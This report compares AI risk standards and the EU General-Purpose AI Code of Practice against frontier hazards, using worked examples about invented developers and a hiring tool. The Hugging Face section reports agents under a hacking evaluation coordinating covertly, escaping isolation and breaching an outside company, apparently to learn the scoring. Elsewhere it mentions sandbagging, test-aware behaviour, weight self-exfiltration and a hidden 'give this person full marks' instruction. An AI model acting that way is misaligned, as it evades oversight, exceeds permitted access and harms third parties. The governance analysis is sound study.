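The system's intended purpose shapes most of the process. The provider (the company supplying the system) sets criteria for acceptable risk in light of it, and the clause on identifying risks begins with it. The provider next considers reasonably foreseeable misuse, defined as use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Such misuse can be deliberate. Performance is also defined as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

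This works for a product with a defined job, but a general-purpose model may both write poems and repair software. If its developer describes the purpose as "answering questions and carrying out tasks", almost any use fits. A longer list of uses would still be incomplete. The developer could forbid help with weapons in its terms of service and treat any such help as foreseeable misuse. It would then have to estimate how likely that misuse is, and Alder's and Birch's estimates of likelihood differed by a factor of 100 despite coming from identical trials.

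Loss of control fits less well under misuse, because a model can resist correction without anyone misusing it. A provider could still identify this behaviour as a hazard when examining the system's characteristics. But neither this nor any other frontier hazard is mentioned in the draft's clause headings, and the annex of example hazards is only informative.

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Bisconti and Galisai defend this approach for general standards because an error rate suitable for moderating online posts would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They suggest that more specific standards should set the limits. A standard for frontier models could do this, although their examples are sectors such as healthcare and transport. Without one, Alder and Birch could still reach opposite decisions if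 prEN 18228 were extended to model developers.

### A hiring tool built on a frontier model

Suppose a company called Rowan sells a tool that scores job applicants based on their applications. The tool runs on a frontier model that Rowan rents from Alder. It is high-risk because it evaluates job applicants. Rowan supplies it under its own name, so Rowan is the provider and has to meet the legal requirements. The table shows what these could involve under each subject in M/613, although most of the standards are still drafts.

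| Subject | Article of the Act | What Rowan would do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Find and reduce risks to applicants, such as unfair rejection |
| Datasets | 10 | Check that its training and test applications represent real applicants |
| Logging | 12 | Record events that help people to investigate a faulty score |
| Transparency | 13 | Tell employers what the tool can and cannot do |
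| Human oversight | 14 | Let recruiters question and override a score |
| Accuracy | 15 | Measure how well scores identify qualified applicants |
| Robustness | 15 | Check that an unusual page layout does not change the score |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Block hidden instructions in an application, such as "give this person full marks" |
| Quality management | 17 | Assign responsibilities and monitor the tool after sale |
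| Conformity assessment | 43 | Check the tool against the requirements before sale, which the Act lets hiring-tool providers do themselves |

For risk management, Rowan tests whether the tool treats older applicants fairly. It writes 500 applications and makes two versions of each, identical except that one suggests the applicant is over 55. The tool shortlists 150 of the younger versions and 105 of the older ones:

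(105 ÷ 500) ÷ (150 ÷ 500) = 0.7

This ratio is below the 0.9 minimum Rowan had set, so the risk is unacceptable. Rowan removes dates of birth and graduation from the applications before the model processes them, then repeats the test. The tool now shortlists 141 of the older versions, which raises the ratio to 0.94. Rowan chose the 0.9 limit itself, since the draft standard sets none. But EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment, so a rejected applicant would have some basis for challenging a more lenient limit. Nothing comparable exists for how much help a model may give someone planning a biological attack.

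Rowan depends on Alder to meet some of its duties. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the enquiry draft of EN 18286, has clauses on the supply chain and on changes to AI systems. If Alder replaces the model with a new version, Rowan should consider whether its age test is still valid. Article 53 requires Alder to give companies like Rowan information about the model's capabilities and limitations. Rowan needs this information to build a safe hiring tool, but can reasonably ignore any that is unrelated to hiring.

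Rowan could complete every task in the table without learning whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The tool takes in applications and produces scores, so ordinary tests of it would not show this. If the tool also had a text box for recruiters' questions, Rowan would have to consider that someone might ask about pathogens, because misuse can be deliberate. Rowan could limit the box to questions about applicants, but anyone with access to the model through another product could still ask about pathogens.

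The standards also give Rowan no reason to ask whether the model can find weaknesses in power-grid software, or whether Alder protects the model's weights from theft. Loss of control is less clear-cut. It matters to a hiring tool because a model that recognised Rowan's age test and behaved better during it would make the result worthless. Rowan could compare test scores with real ones, but it cannot examine how Alder trained the model.

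If 300 companies built hiring tools on a model from a hypothetical developer, Alder, all 300 could properly assess their tools under the harmonised standards without anyone testing the model for biological misuse. The same would be true if Alder sold a hiring tool itself, because the standards would apply to the tool rather than the model. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 of the AI Act makes Alder responsible for the risks these assessments don't cover, and Alder can use the Code of Practice to show how it has addressed them.

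## Gap analyses of the standards against frontier risks

In a gap analysis, an analyst lists the risks that matter and records which of them each text in a set covers. This is more systematic than following one hiring tool through the European standards, which reveals one gap. The results depend heavily on how the analysis is set up.

### How the set-up moves the result

The taxonomy, or structured list of risks, that an analyst starts with largely determines what kinds of gap the analysis can find. *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (2025) scored ISO's AI standards against regional laws. It reported weaknesses on bias and accountability against Colorado law and on privacy against Chinese law, and proposed regional annexes. An analysis based on privacy and discrimination law will find gaps in those areas, but it will not show whether the standards address biological weapons.

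The choice of texts matters almost as much. The 2024 outline of SC 42's TS 25568 names biological weapons, but an analysis limited to published standards would exclude it. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) coded 13 documents for the safeguards they propose. Several were written for frontier developers, so the results show what specialists recommend and are little guide to formal standards. Some of the 13 also list safeguards without linking them to any risk, so a coder has to guess what each one covers.

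A project at MIT scored more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and policy documents from 1 to 3 on their coverage of each of 24 kinds of risk. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), good coverage requires clear and specific references with at least several sentences of description. Under this rule, three paragraphs of background on biological weapons could count as good coverage, but a single sentence forbidding the release of any model that helps novices build them would not.

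The analyst then codes the texts, either whole or clause by clause, and this choice affects how much coverage the analysis finds. ISO/IEC 42001 covers harm to society when coded as one document, because it requires an impact assessment that includes such harm. Its Annex A has 38 controls, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), and only a few of them cover that harm when coded separately.

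Finally, a second reader should check the coding, and a high rate of agreement can mislead when most cells are empty. Suppose two readers each mark 10 cells out of 100 as covered, but have only five of those in common. They disagree on 10 cells and agree on 90. Two readers who marked 10 cells each at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is then:

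(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

That is mediocre, and the readers agree on only a third of the cells that either would call covered (5 out of 15).

The MIT project used a language model to classify more than 950 documents. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that worked on the project, reports in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* that the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The best-covered risks were governance failure, security weaknesses in AI systems, and lack of transparency. The least covered included risks from several AI agents interacting. Six documents give little reason to trust the model on rare hazards, which may hardly have appeared in them. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI governance landscape* (2026) calls the patterns indicative and notes that most of the documents are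 American. These patterns are weak evidence about ISO/IEC standards in particular.

### The Oxford comparison of October 2025

The most detailed comparison of formal standards with frontier practice is qualitative. In a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ziosi and colleagues compared ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and ISO 14971 with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. They chose these companies because their frameworks were among the most established, and left ISO/IEC 42001 out of the detailed comparison. They looked for strengths in both the standards and the companies' frameworks at each step of risk management.

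| Step | What the standards do better | What the developers' frameworks do better |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Make top management accountable, separate oversight from management, require adequate resources and continual improvement | Provide channels for reporting non-compliance and sometimes serious incidents; some use outside evaluators |
| Risk criteria | Tie criteria to likelihood and consequences | Set specific thresholds for specific hazards |
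| Identification | Search broadly, including for the limits of the organisation's own knowledge | Start from a list of catastrophic risks |
| Analysis | Combine several techniques and estimate the level of risk | Test the model itself, with early signs that trigger deeper tests |
| Evaluation | Record, communicate and validate the result; Guide 51 repeats the evaluation after safeguards | Connect results directly to decisions, such as stopping development |
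| Treatment | Justify the choice of treatment, plan it and check the remaining risk | Name safeguards made for AI, such as misuse filters and staged release |

ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address reporting serious incidents. Risk standards also rarely include external stress-testing or early indicators of when a company should run a more expensive test. Some developers test a model with extra software tools attached, to approximate what customers will later build with it. The memo found no precedent for this in AI risk standards.

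The developers' weaknesses are harder to see from the outside. Developers may state in their frameworks that a model has reached a capability threshold without explaining how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether a tier for biological weapons represents the same level of risk as the equivalent tier for automated AI research. They found few explanations of why thresholds were set where they are, though Anthropic says it modelled its levels loosely on the US rules for handling dangerous organisms.

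Risk identification shows the trade-off. OpenAI considers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. These criteria keep the list short enough to test properly, but they exclude severe risks that nobody can measure yet. A process based on ISO 31000 would at least record those risks and the uncertainty about them. Red teaming has a similar problem, because companies cite it both for discovering new risks and for testing safeguards, often without explaining which they did.

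The memo's judgements rest on close reading by 23 authors, without counts to support words such as "rarely" and "often", so another team could reasonably place several entries differently. The authors saw only what the companies had published in 2025, and they acknowledge that the companies may have some of the missing reasoning internally. The broad result is still believable, because an ISO standard has to suit a pump manufacturer as well as an AI laboratory, whereas a developer writes its framework for a handful of its own models.

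### The open problems of February 2026

Some gaps would remain even if a committee copied the best entries from both sides. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, reviewed the literature at each stage of risk management and listed questions that nobody has settled. They sorted each one by type: frontier practice conflicts with established risk management, scientists do not agree, or people agree on what to do but do it badly. Adding up their entries gives 39 problems:

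| Stage | Conflict with established risk management | No scientific consensus | Poor implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Identification | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Analysis | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Mitigation | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 19 | 8 | 12 | 39 |

Most of the scientific disagreement is about analysis, which includes testing models and estimating risk. A frontier standard would also need the most technical detail in this area. The entries name standards bodies among those who should act on 12 of the 39 problems. The authors warn that poorly explored areas produce fewer clearly stated problems, so a short list for a stage does not mean that the stage has few problems.

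One problem concerns the baseline. Product safety traditionally asks how dangerous a product is, but many frontier developers ask how much danger a model adds compared with something else, such as an earlier model or a competitor's. Suppose each new model may be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. Every release passes, yet after ten releases the permitted risk has grown to:

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6 times the original level

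Under ISO/IEC 23894, each company defines its own measure of risk. The UK nuclear industry instead uses fixed limits. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

Combining risks is also an unsolved problem. A company may judge its biological, cyber and manipulation risks separately and find each acceptable, but existing frameworks give little help in deciding whether the total is acceptable. It is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should always block a release.

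For loss of control, Ziosi and colleagues point to the lack of historical data. Engineers can use decades of records to estimate how often a valve sticks, but no comparable record exists of AI systems escaping their operators' control. Ziosi and colleagues also draw attention to developers' internal use of their most advanced systems, which often begins before release. Outsiders know very little about how developers decide to allow this use, and most of the relevant standards and policies focus more on release.

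IEC 31010, a catalogue of risk assessment techniques, calls for independent review of a risk analysis. But risk standards offer little guidance on what independence means when the developer picks and pays the reviewer and controls access to the model.

### Two proposals for filling the gaps

Researchers have also written guidance for frontier AI based on the general standards. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, adapts the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894 for developers of large models. A profile here is a set of practices selected for one kind of user.

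The Berkeley profile names all four kinds of frontier risk. Its list of factors that could make harm catastrophic includes cyber and mass-casualty weapons, the ability to manipulate or deceive people, and "loss of understanding and control of an AI system in a real-world context". The January 2025 version added more on sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it can during a test of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out nine high-priority steps as minimum expectations, including these:

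- set limits on acceptable risk, and check them before each major investment in development or deployment;
- use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities;
- keep track of important risks even when nobody can measure them yet.

The last of these would fix the weakness in OpenAI's list of conditions. But the profile lets each developer set its own limits, so Alder and Birch, the two invented companies with identical trial results, could both follow it and still reach different conclusions about their models.

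A companion document maps the profile to standards and regulations. NIST has published a similar table comparing its own framework with ISO/IEC 23894. In that table, the "Measure" function corresponds to the ISO/IEC clauses on defining risk criteria, assessing consequences and likelihood, and evaluating risk, among others. A developer can use such mappings to put a test for biological misuse in the right place in an ISO/IEC process. But the mappings can also make a standard look more specific than it is, since the clause on assessing consequences covers tests for minor harms as well as tests for biological misuse.

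SaferAI, a French non-profit, took a more quantitative approach in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). It found that developers' policies lacked a well-defined limit on risk, a quantitative assessment, and a systematic search for risks. It proposed that a developer first set a risk tolerance, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then sets measurable thresholds for signs of danger, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks, and for how well the safeguards work. Together, the tolerance and the danger threshold determine how good the safeguards must be.

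The earlier estimate for Alder can illustrate this. Alder expected 50 serious attempts a year to misuse its model for a biological attack, and put the added chance of success at 0.001. If it tolerates one additional attack in 1,000 years, the share of attempts that may get past its safeguards is:

0.001 ÷ (50 × 0.001) = 0.02

The safeguards must therefore stop 98% of attempts. If Alder's next model raises the added chance of success to 0.004, the safeguards must stop 99.5%. Under SaferAI's framework, a company that cannot reach the required level must pause development.

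This is considerably stricter than ISO/IEC 23894, but the result depends on how accurate the estimates are. Birch expected five attempts a year, so with the same tolerance and model it could let a fifth of them through. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts to improve the estimates, and argue that regulators should set the tolerance, as they do in aviation. Without a regulator, they want each developer to state its own tolerance publicly, which would at least let outsiders see where Alder and Birch differ.

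### Sixteen texts against the four kinds of risk

The table below applies the four questions about coverage to 16 formal texts. It leaves out Guide 51, which is for committees, and the vocabulary standards. Each cell shows, in order, whether the text applies to the developer of a general-purpose model, names the hazard, gives a threshold or test, and requires action at a threshold. Y means yes, P means partly or under conditions, and N means no. A lowercase "p" marks answers based on a preview, headings or a scope statement, and a "d" marks those based on a draft, proposal or outline.

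| Text | Mass-casualty weapons | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000, risk management | YNNN | YNNN | YNNN | YNNN |
| ISO/IEC 23894, AI risk; ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | YNNN p | YNNN p | YNNN p | YNNN p |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | YNNP p | YNNP p | YNNP p | YNNP p |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 and 42119-3, testing | YNPN p | YNPN p | YNPN p | YNPN p |
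| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, red teaming; IEEE P3419, language models | YNPN d | YNPN d | YNPN d | YNPN d |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, text-to-text systems | PPPN d | PPPN d | PNPN d | PPPN d |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568, generative AI risks | PYNN d | PYNN d | YYNN d | PYNN d |
| ISO/IEC's controllability specification | YNNN p | YNNN p | YPPN p | YNNN p |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440-2, functional safety | PNNN p/d | PNNN p/d | PNPN p/d | PNNN p/d |
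| IEEE 7009, fail-safe design | PNNN p | PNNN p | PPPN p | PNNN p |
| EN 18286, quality management | PNNN d | PNNN d | PNNN d | PNNN d |
| prEN 18228, risk management | PNNP d | PNNP d | PNNP d | PNNP d |

The 16 texts and four risks make 64 combinations. All 64 count as covered if a text only has to apply to frontier developers in some circumstances. Nine count if the text must also name the hazard at least partly. The text names the hazard fully in only four, all from the 2024 outline of TS 25568. No text gives a threshold for any of the hazards. The partial answers to the third question are general test methods that a developer could use for biological misuse but that are not specific to it.

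ISO/IEC 42001 and prEN 18228 score P on the last question because they tie duties to limits the company chooses. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that, under ISO/IEC 42001, the definition of unacceptable risk must come from context, contracts or the law. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) adds that management-system standards leave open what tests of the system reveal.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that international and European standards differ more in concept than in coverage. It describes ISO/IEC 42001 as managing risk to the organisation and EN 18286 as managing risk to people outside it. This overstates the contrast, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of the consequences for individuals and societies. The paper is more convincing when it lists systemic-risk mitigation among the subjects that European standards would have to add.

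### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 can be used to test the loss-of-control column. OpenAI was testing how well a large group of its agents could hack when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, investigated and published its findings in August. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they had been exchanging messages on an unapproved message board, and several hundred joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

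Three precautions would have been relevant: checking that the agents could not reach outside systems, watching for contact among the agents, and being able to stop all of them quickly.

Among the AI management standards, ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to covering frontier risks. A company whose certificate covers its research must assess and treat the risks of that work, and an auditor could ask whether the assessment included tests of a model's hacking skills. But no public control mentions containment. ISO 31000 recommends a similar approach but does not require it.

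The controllability specification is more relevant in substance because it covers observing an AI system's state and regaining control of it. It treats a system as out of control when the system cannot receive or carry out instructions. OpenAI's agents may well have been able to obey a stop command, but for days nobody knew one was needed. IEEE 7009 would have helped if the designers had treated the whole group of agents as one autonomous system and graded how safely it failed. The functional safety texts start from physical injury or damage to property and the environment, so they hardly apply to a break-in at a data company.

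The testing standards concern whether a test produces sound results, and their public scopes do not mention protecting outsiders from the test itself. The red-teaming draft could still add such protection, because it covers how to run an exercise. The European standards would not have applied, because they cover only high-risk systems. The 2024 outline of TS 25568 lists the hazard but includes no controls for it.

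The closest existing requirement is probably in ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security management, rather than in an AI standard. ISO/IEC 27001 has controls for separating networks and for keeping test environments apart from live ones, and a certified company must apply these controls or justify leaving them out. But they are meant to protect the company's own information, and a company could satisfy an auditor with a network diagram even if the agents later get around the separation it shows.

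No clause in the 16 texts therefore clearly required any of the three precautions. One incident cannot show how often this gap would matter. A general duty to isolate agents also might not have changed the outcome, because OpenAI had apparently intended to isolate them.

### Paywalls, drafts and overlapping authors

Every row except the one for ISO 31000 relies on a preview or a draft. A single sentence about weapons in the paywalled part of ISO/IEC 23894 would change an N to a Y. An unseen numerical threshold for biological misuse is much less likely than an unseen mention of weapons, because a threshold would presumably need its own heading. The answers to the third and fourth questions are therefore more reliable than those to the second.

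Four combinations fully name a hazard, but that number could change with the drafts. It falls to zero if the committee has cut the frontier hazards from TS 25568 since 2024, and rises if the editors of the text-to-text testing standard borrow the list in TS 25568.

Many of the analysts also have a stake in the answer. James Gealy edits that testing standard for SC 42 and helped write both the memo and *Open Problems*. A staff member of the Standards Council of Canada also helped write the memo. People who write standards know the texts far better than outsiders, but they also have reason to find gaps that a new standard could fill. Contributors to SaferAI's framework and to the Berkeley profile also helped write *Open Problems*, so four documents that reach similar conclusions amount to fewer than four independent confirmations.

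### Missing words and missing duties

*Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 policy instruments against a list of risks. In nearly nine in ten pairings, the instrument either didn't mention the risk or addressed it in language with no operative effect. Combining these two categories shows how weak the coverage is overall, but it hides a difference that matters for fixing it. A committee can sometimes turn existing advice into a requirement by changing "should" to "shall", but it has to write provisions on a missing topic from scratch.

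ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for companies but never mentions biological weapons, so these requirements apply to such weapons only if the company raises the subject. The outline of TS 25568 mentions biological weapons but doesn't yet require anyone to do anything about them. The outline still has some value, since an auditor working under ISO/IEC 42001 could cite it and ask why the company had ignored the hazard.

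A requirement can also address a risk without naming it. In the Hugging Face case, a useful requirement might have been for people outside the test team to try to escape the test environment, and record the result, before the organisation tested agents for hacking skills. An auditor could verify that this was done, but a coder searching the text for "loss of control" would record a gap.

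## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The 16 texts in the gap analysis contain very little specific to frontier hazards. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, names all four hazards and commits signatories to assess each one. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few whose models have systemic risk.

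### Drafting without national votes

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) lists nine chairs and vice-chairs for the Safety and Security chapter. One of them, Marta Ziosi, also led the Oxford comparison of risk standards with developers' frameworks.

Model developers, companies that build on their models, academics and civil society groups all took part in the drafting process, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers could comment as companies, whereas in SC 42 their staff need a national body or liaison organisation to appoint them. The chairs published successive drafts and revised them in response to comments. Comments on the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included responses to a survey open until 30 March 2025. That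 draft had 16 safety and security commitments, according to the European Commission, and the final text has ten. The drafters may have merged some commitments, so the lower number doesn't show that the Code became weaker.

Countries did not vote on the text, and their representatives on the AI Board assessed it only after publication. The AI Act required a code by 2 May 2025 and let the Commission impose common rules if none was ready by August, so a developer that held up the drafting risked binding rules instead. The Code was ten weeks late, but Andrews notes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it still appeared three weeks before the developers' legal duties began. The chairs put the drafting time at nine months in a statement published with the online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter* from the Future of Life Institute, a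 non-profit that works on AI risk. ISO/IEC rules normally allow 36 months for a standard.

### The framework and the four specified risks

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risk. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market and review it at least once a year. During development, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it sets in advance, such as a given amount of training compute. It must complete a full assessment before release.

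The full assessment begins with identifying risks. Every signatory must include four, which the Code defines as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".
- **Loss of control:** "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities.
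- **Harmful manipulation:** "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at important decision-makers.

The word "reliably" makes the second definition much stricter than ISO/IEC's entry on controllability. The Code also lists deception, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed as possible causes of loss of control, so a model that ignores an order to stop clearly falls under the term.

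Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. They start from five broad types, such as risks to public health and to society as a whole, and consider a long list of capabilities and tendencies that could create them. This partly combines the strengths that Ziosi and colleagues found on each side, a list of known catastrophes and a broad search for others. Signatories then write scenarios of how each risk they identify could lead to harm.

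### Testing the model and estimating the risk

Risk analysis combines background research, tests of the AI model, a risk model of how the harm could occur, and an estimate of its probability and severity. Monitoring continues after release.

The Code's testing requirements are more detailed than anything in the public scope of SC 42's testing series. Testers must elicit at least as much capability from the model as the relevant attackers could, including by retraining it or giving it extra tools. They must also minimise the risk that the model hides its abilities during the test. Under the Code, 20 business days is a reasonable minimum for most evaluations, and testers get access to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

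Birch, one of the two invented companies, had assessed only its own chat product. The Code would also require it to test the model without safeguards and with the tools customers are likely to attach. Birch's estimate of how many people will attempt an attack would be harder to challenge than its limited testing, because Samwald and colleagues accept estimates in words, such as "moderate", as well as numbers, and supply no figure for the number of attackers. The hundredfold difference between Alder's estimate and Birch's could therefore remain, although both companies would have to explain their assumptions to the regulator.

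### Risk tiers and the decision to proceed

For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory states which safeguards each tier requires and justifies why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

Birch's limit, that at least half of the novices with the model succeed, could serve as a tier. Nothing in the Code sets a lower figure. But Birch would have to add a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and for improvements after release. Suppose its earlier models scored up to 2.2 times as high once customers had found better ways to use them. In the trial, 24% of the novices with the model succeeded, so a margin of that size gives:

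0.24 × 2.2 ≈ 0.53

This is above Birch's limit, so the company could no longer call the risk acceptable. Birch chooses both the limit and the margin, and with a smaller margin it could still call the risk acceptable.

The Code requires much firmer action on unacceptable risks than ISO 31000, which lets an organisation retain a risk by informed decision. Signatories commit to "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. Because the commitment covers development and use as well as release, it also applies to models that a company uses internally.

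### Safeguards and security

The Code requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as attempts to retrain the model or trick it into answering. It gives examples, including filtering the training data, blocking dangerous requests and giving access to vetted users first, and signatories choose between them.

The security rules set a more definite minimum. A signatory must protect its model against outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It must also guard against insiders, including the model itself if it tries to copy its own weights to another computer. The specified measures include encryption, background checks and isolated environments for running the model. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The Code does not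 expressly require protection against foreign intelligence services, though a signatory must consider any other attackers it expects.

### Model reports and outside evaluators

Before release, the signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In the report, the signatory explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It also includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Signatories normally update the reports for their most capable models every six months.

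The AI Office can therefore compare Alder's criteria with Birch's, which no one could do from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The public sees much less, because companies publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or on the market before the Code, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The evaluators may not depend on the company financially or operationally. This goes further than the risk standards, which give little guidance on independence, but the company still selects the evaluator. After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside researchers free access for testing, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

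Different people within the company must manage the risks and check how well the company manages them. The European Commission's October 2026 analysis of these responsibilities compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries and adds a checklist for assigning them.

### Reporting serious incidents

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was, or may well have been, involved.

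| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Near misses have no separate deadline, but a company must take them into account when it reviews its framework and its Model Report, and include any related pattern when it reports a serious incident. A company might therefore not promptly report a model's failed attempt to disable its monitoring.

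OpenAI has signed the Code, and its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach. If so, the Code's five-day deadline would have started when OpenAI learned that its agents were involved. The Code also calls for isolated environments around models, one of the three precautions discussed for that case. But it describes them mainly as a way to stop a model from copying its own weights, and it does not require anyone to try to escape from them before a hacking test begins.

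### How the Code answers the four questions

The Safety and Security chapter scores YYPY in the gap analysis for each of the four kinds of risk. It applies to the developers of the most capable models, names the hazard, and requires action when the risk is unacceptable. None of the 16 formal texts scores close to this for any hazard.

The P is for thresholds and tests. Signatories must test for each hazard and set a tier, but the Code gives no passing score, so Alder and Birch could keep their different limits, as they could under ISO/IEC 42001. Under the Code, however, Birch must justify its limit to a regulator that has probably seen stricter ones.

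### Who signed and what the signature means

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter, had counted 29 signatories in February, and it is unclear why the later list is shorter. Many of the companies on the Commission's list probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter is irrelevant to them for now.

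Meta refused to sign on 18 July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Commission's list of signatories also includes no Chinese developers. These companies still have to comply with the Act for any model they place on the EU market.

Under the Code's objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. According to the law firm UGGC Avocats, it has also announced stricter checks on companies that don't sign.

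### Enforcement from 2 August 2026

For the first year, developers had legal duties but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. The Commission would impose the fine for breaching the Act, because breaking a promise in the Code is not itself an offence.

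*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported two days before the change that OpenAI had described how its practices matched the Code. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. A request is an early step and doesn't mean that the AI Office suspects a breach.

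### The Signatory Taskforce

In February 2026 the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, to help companies apply the Code consistently. At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office explained how data on the use of a released model can help assess systemic risk. Participants also discussed what companies must disclose about the software that collects their training data from websites.

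The most important safety topic was "marginal-risk" clauses. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* says these are for developers that consider advancing their models because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe ones. If every company used such a clause, each risky release could justify the next. The AI Office would accept the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A German trade article, *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, adds that the Office expects strict evidence and procedures. The Code's rule on when to proceed has no exception for competitors' behaviour, so a company would presumably have to write one into its own criteria for acceptable risk.

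Forecasting is another subject that suits joint work. Each framework must estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies may base it on forecasts they have made together. Suppose 12% of novices succeeded with Birch's model a year ago, compared with 24% now, and the rate keeps doubling every year. The model would reach Birch's limit of 50% after:

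log₂(0.50 ÷ 0.24) ≈ 1.06 years, or about 13 months

If the rate doubled every six months, Birch would have little more than half a year. The forecast matters because a signatory that can reasonably foresee a risk soon becoming unacceptable must act before proceeding.

### What "state of the art" requires

The Code often requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", including for testing models, modelling risks and estimating them. Its requirements can therefore become stricter as methods improve, without amendments to the text. The meaning of the phrase also matters a great deal, because a company that uses last year's test could fail to comply.

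The Code's glossary defines best practice as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. It defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Agreement among providers therefore determines what is best practice, but cannot by itself determine what is state of the art. The Code sets up no panel or procedure to decide the latter. A provider records why it chose a method, and the AI Office can ask to see the reasons.

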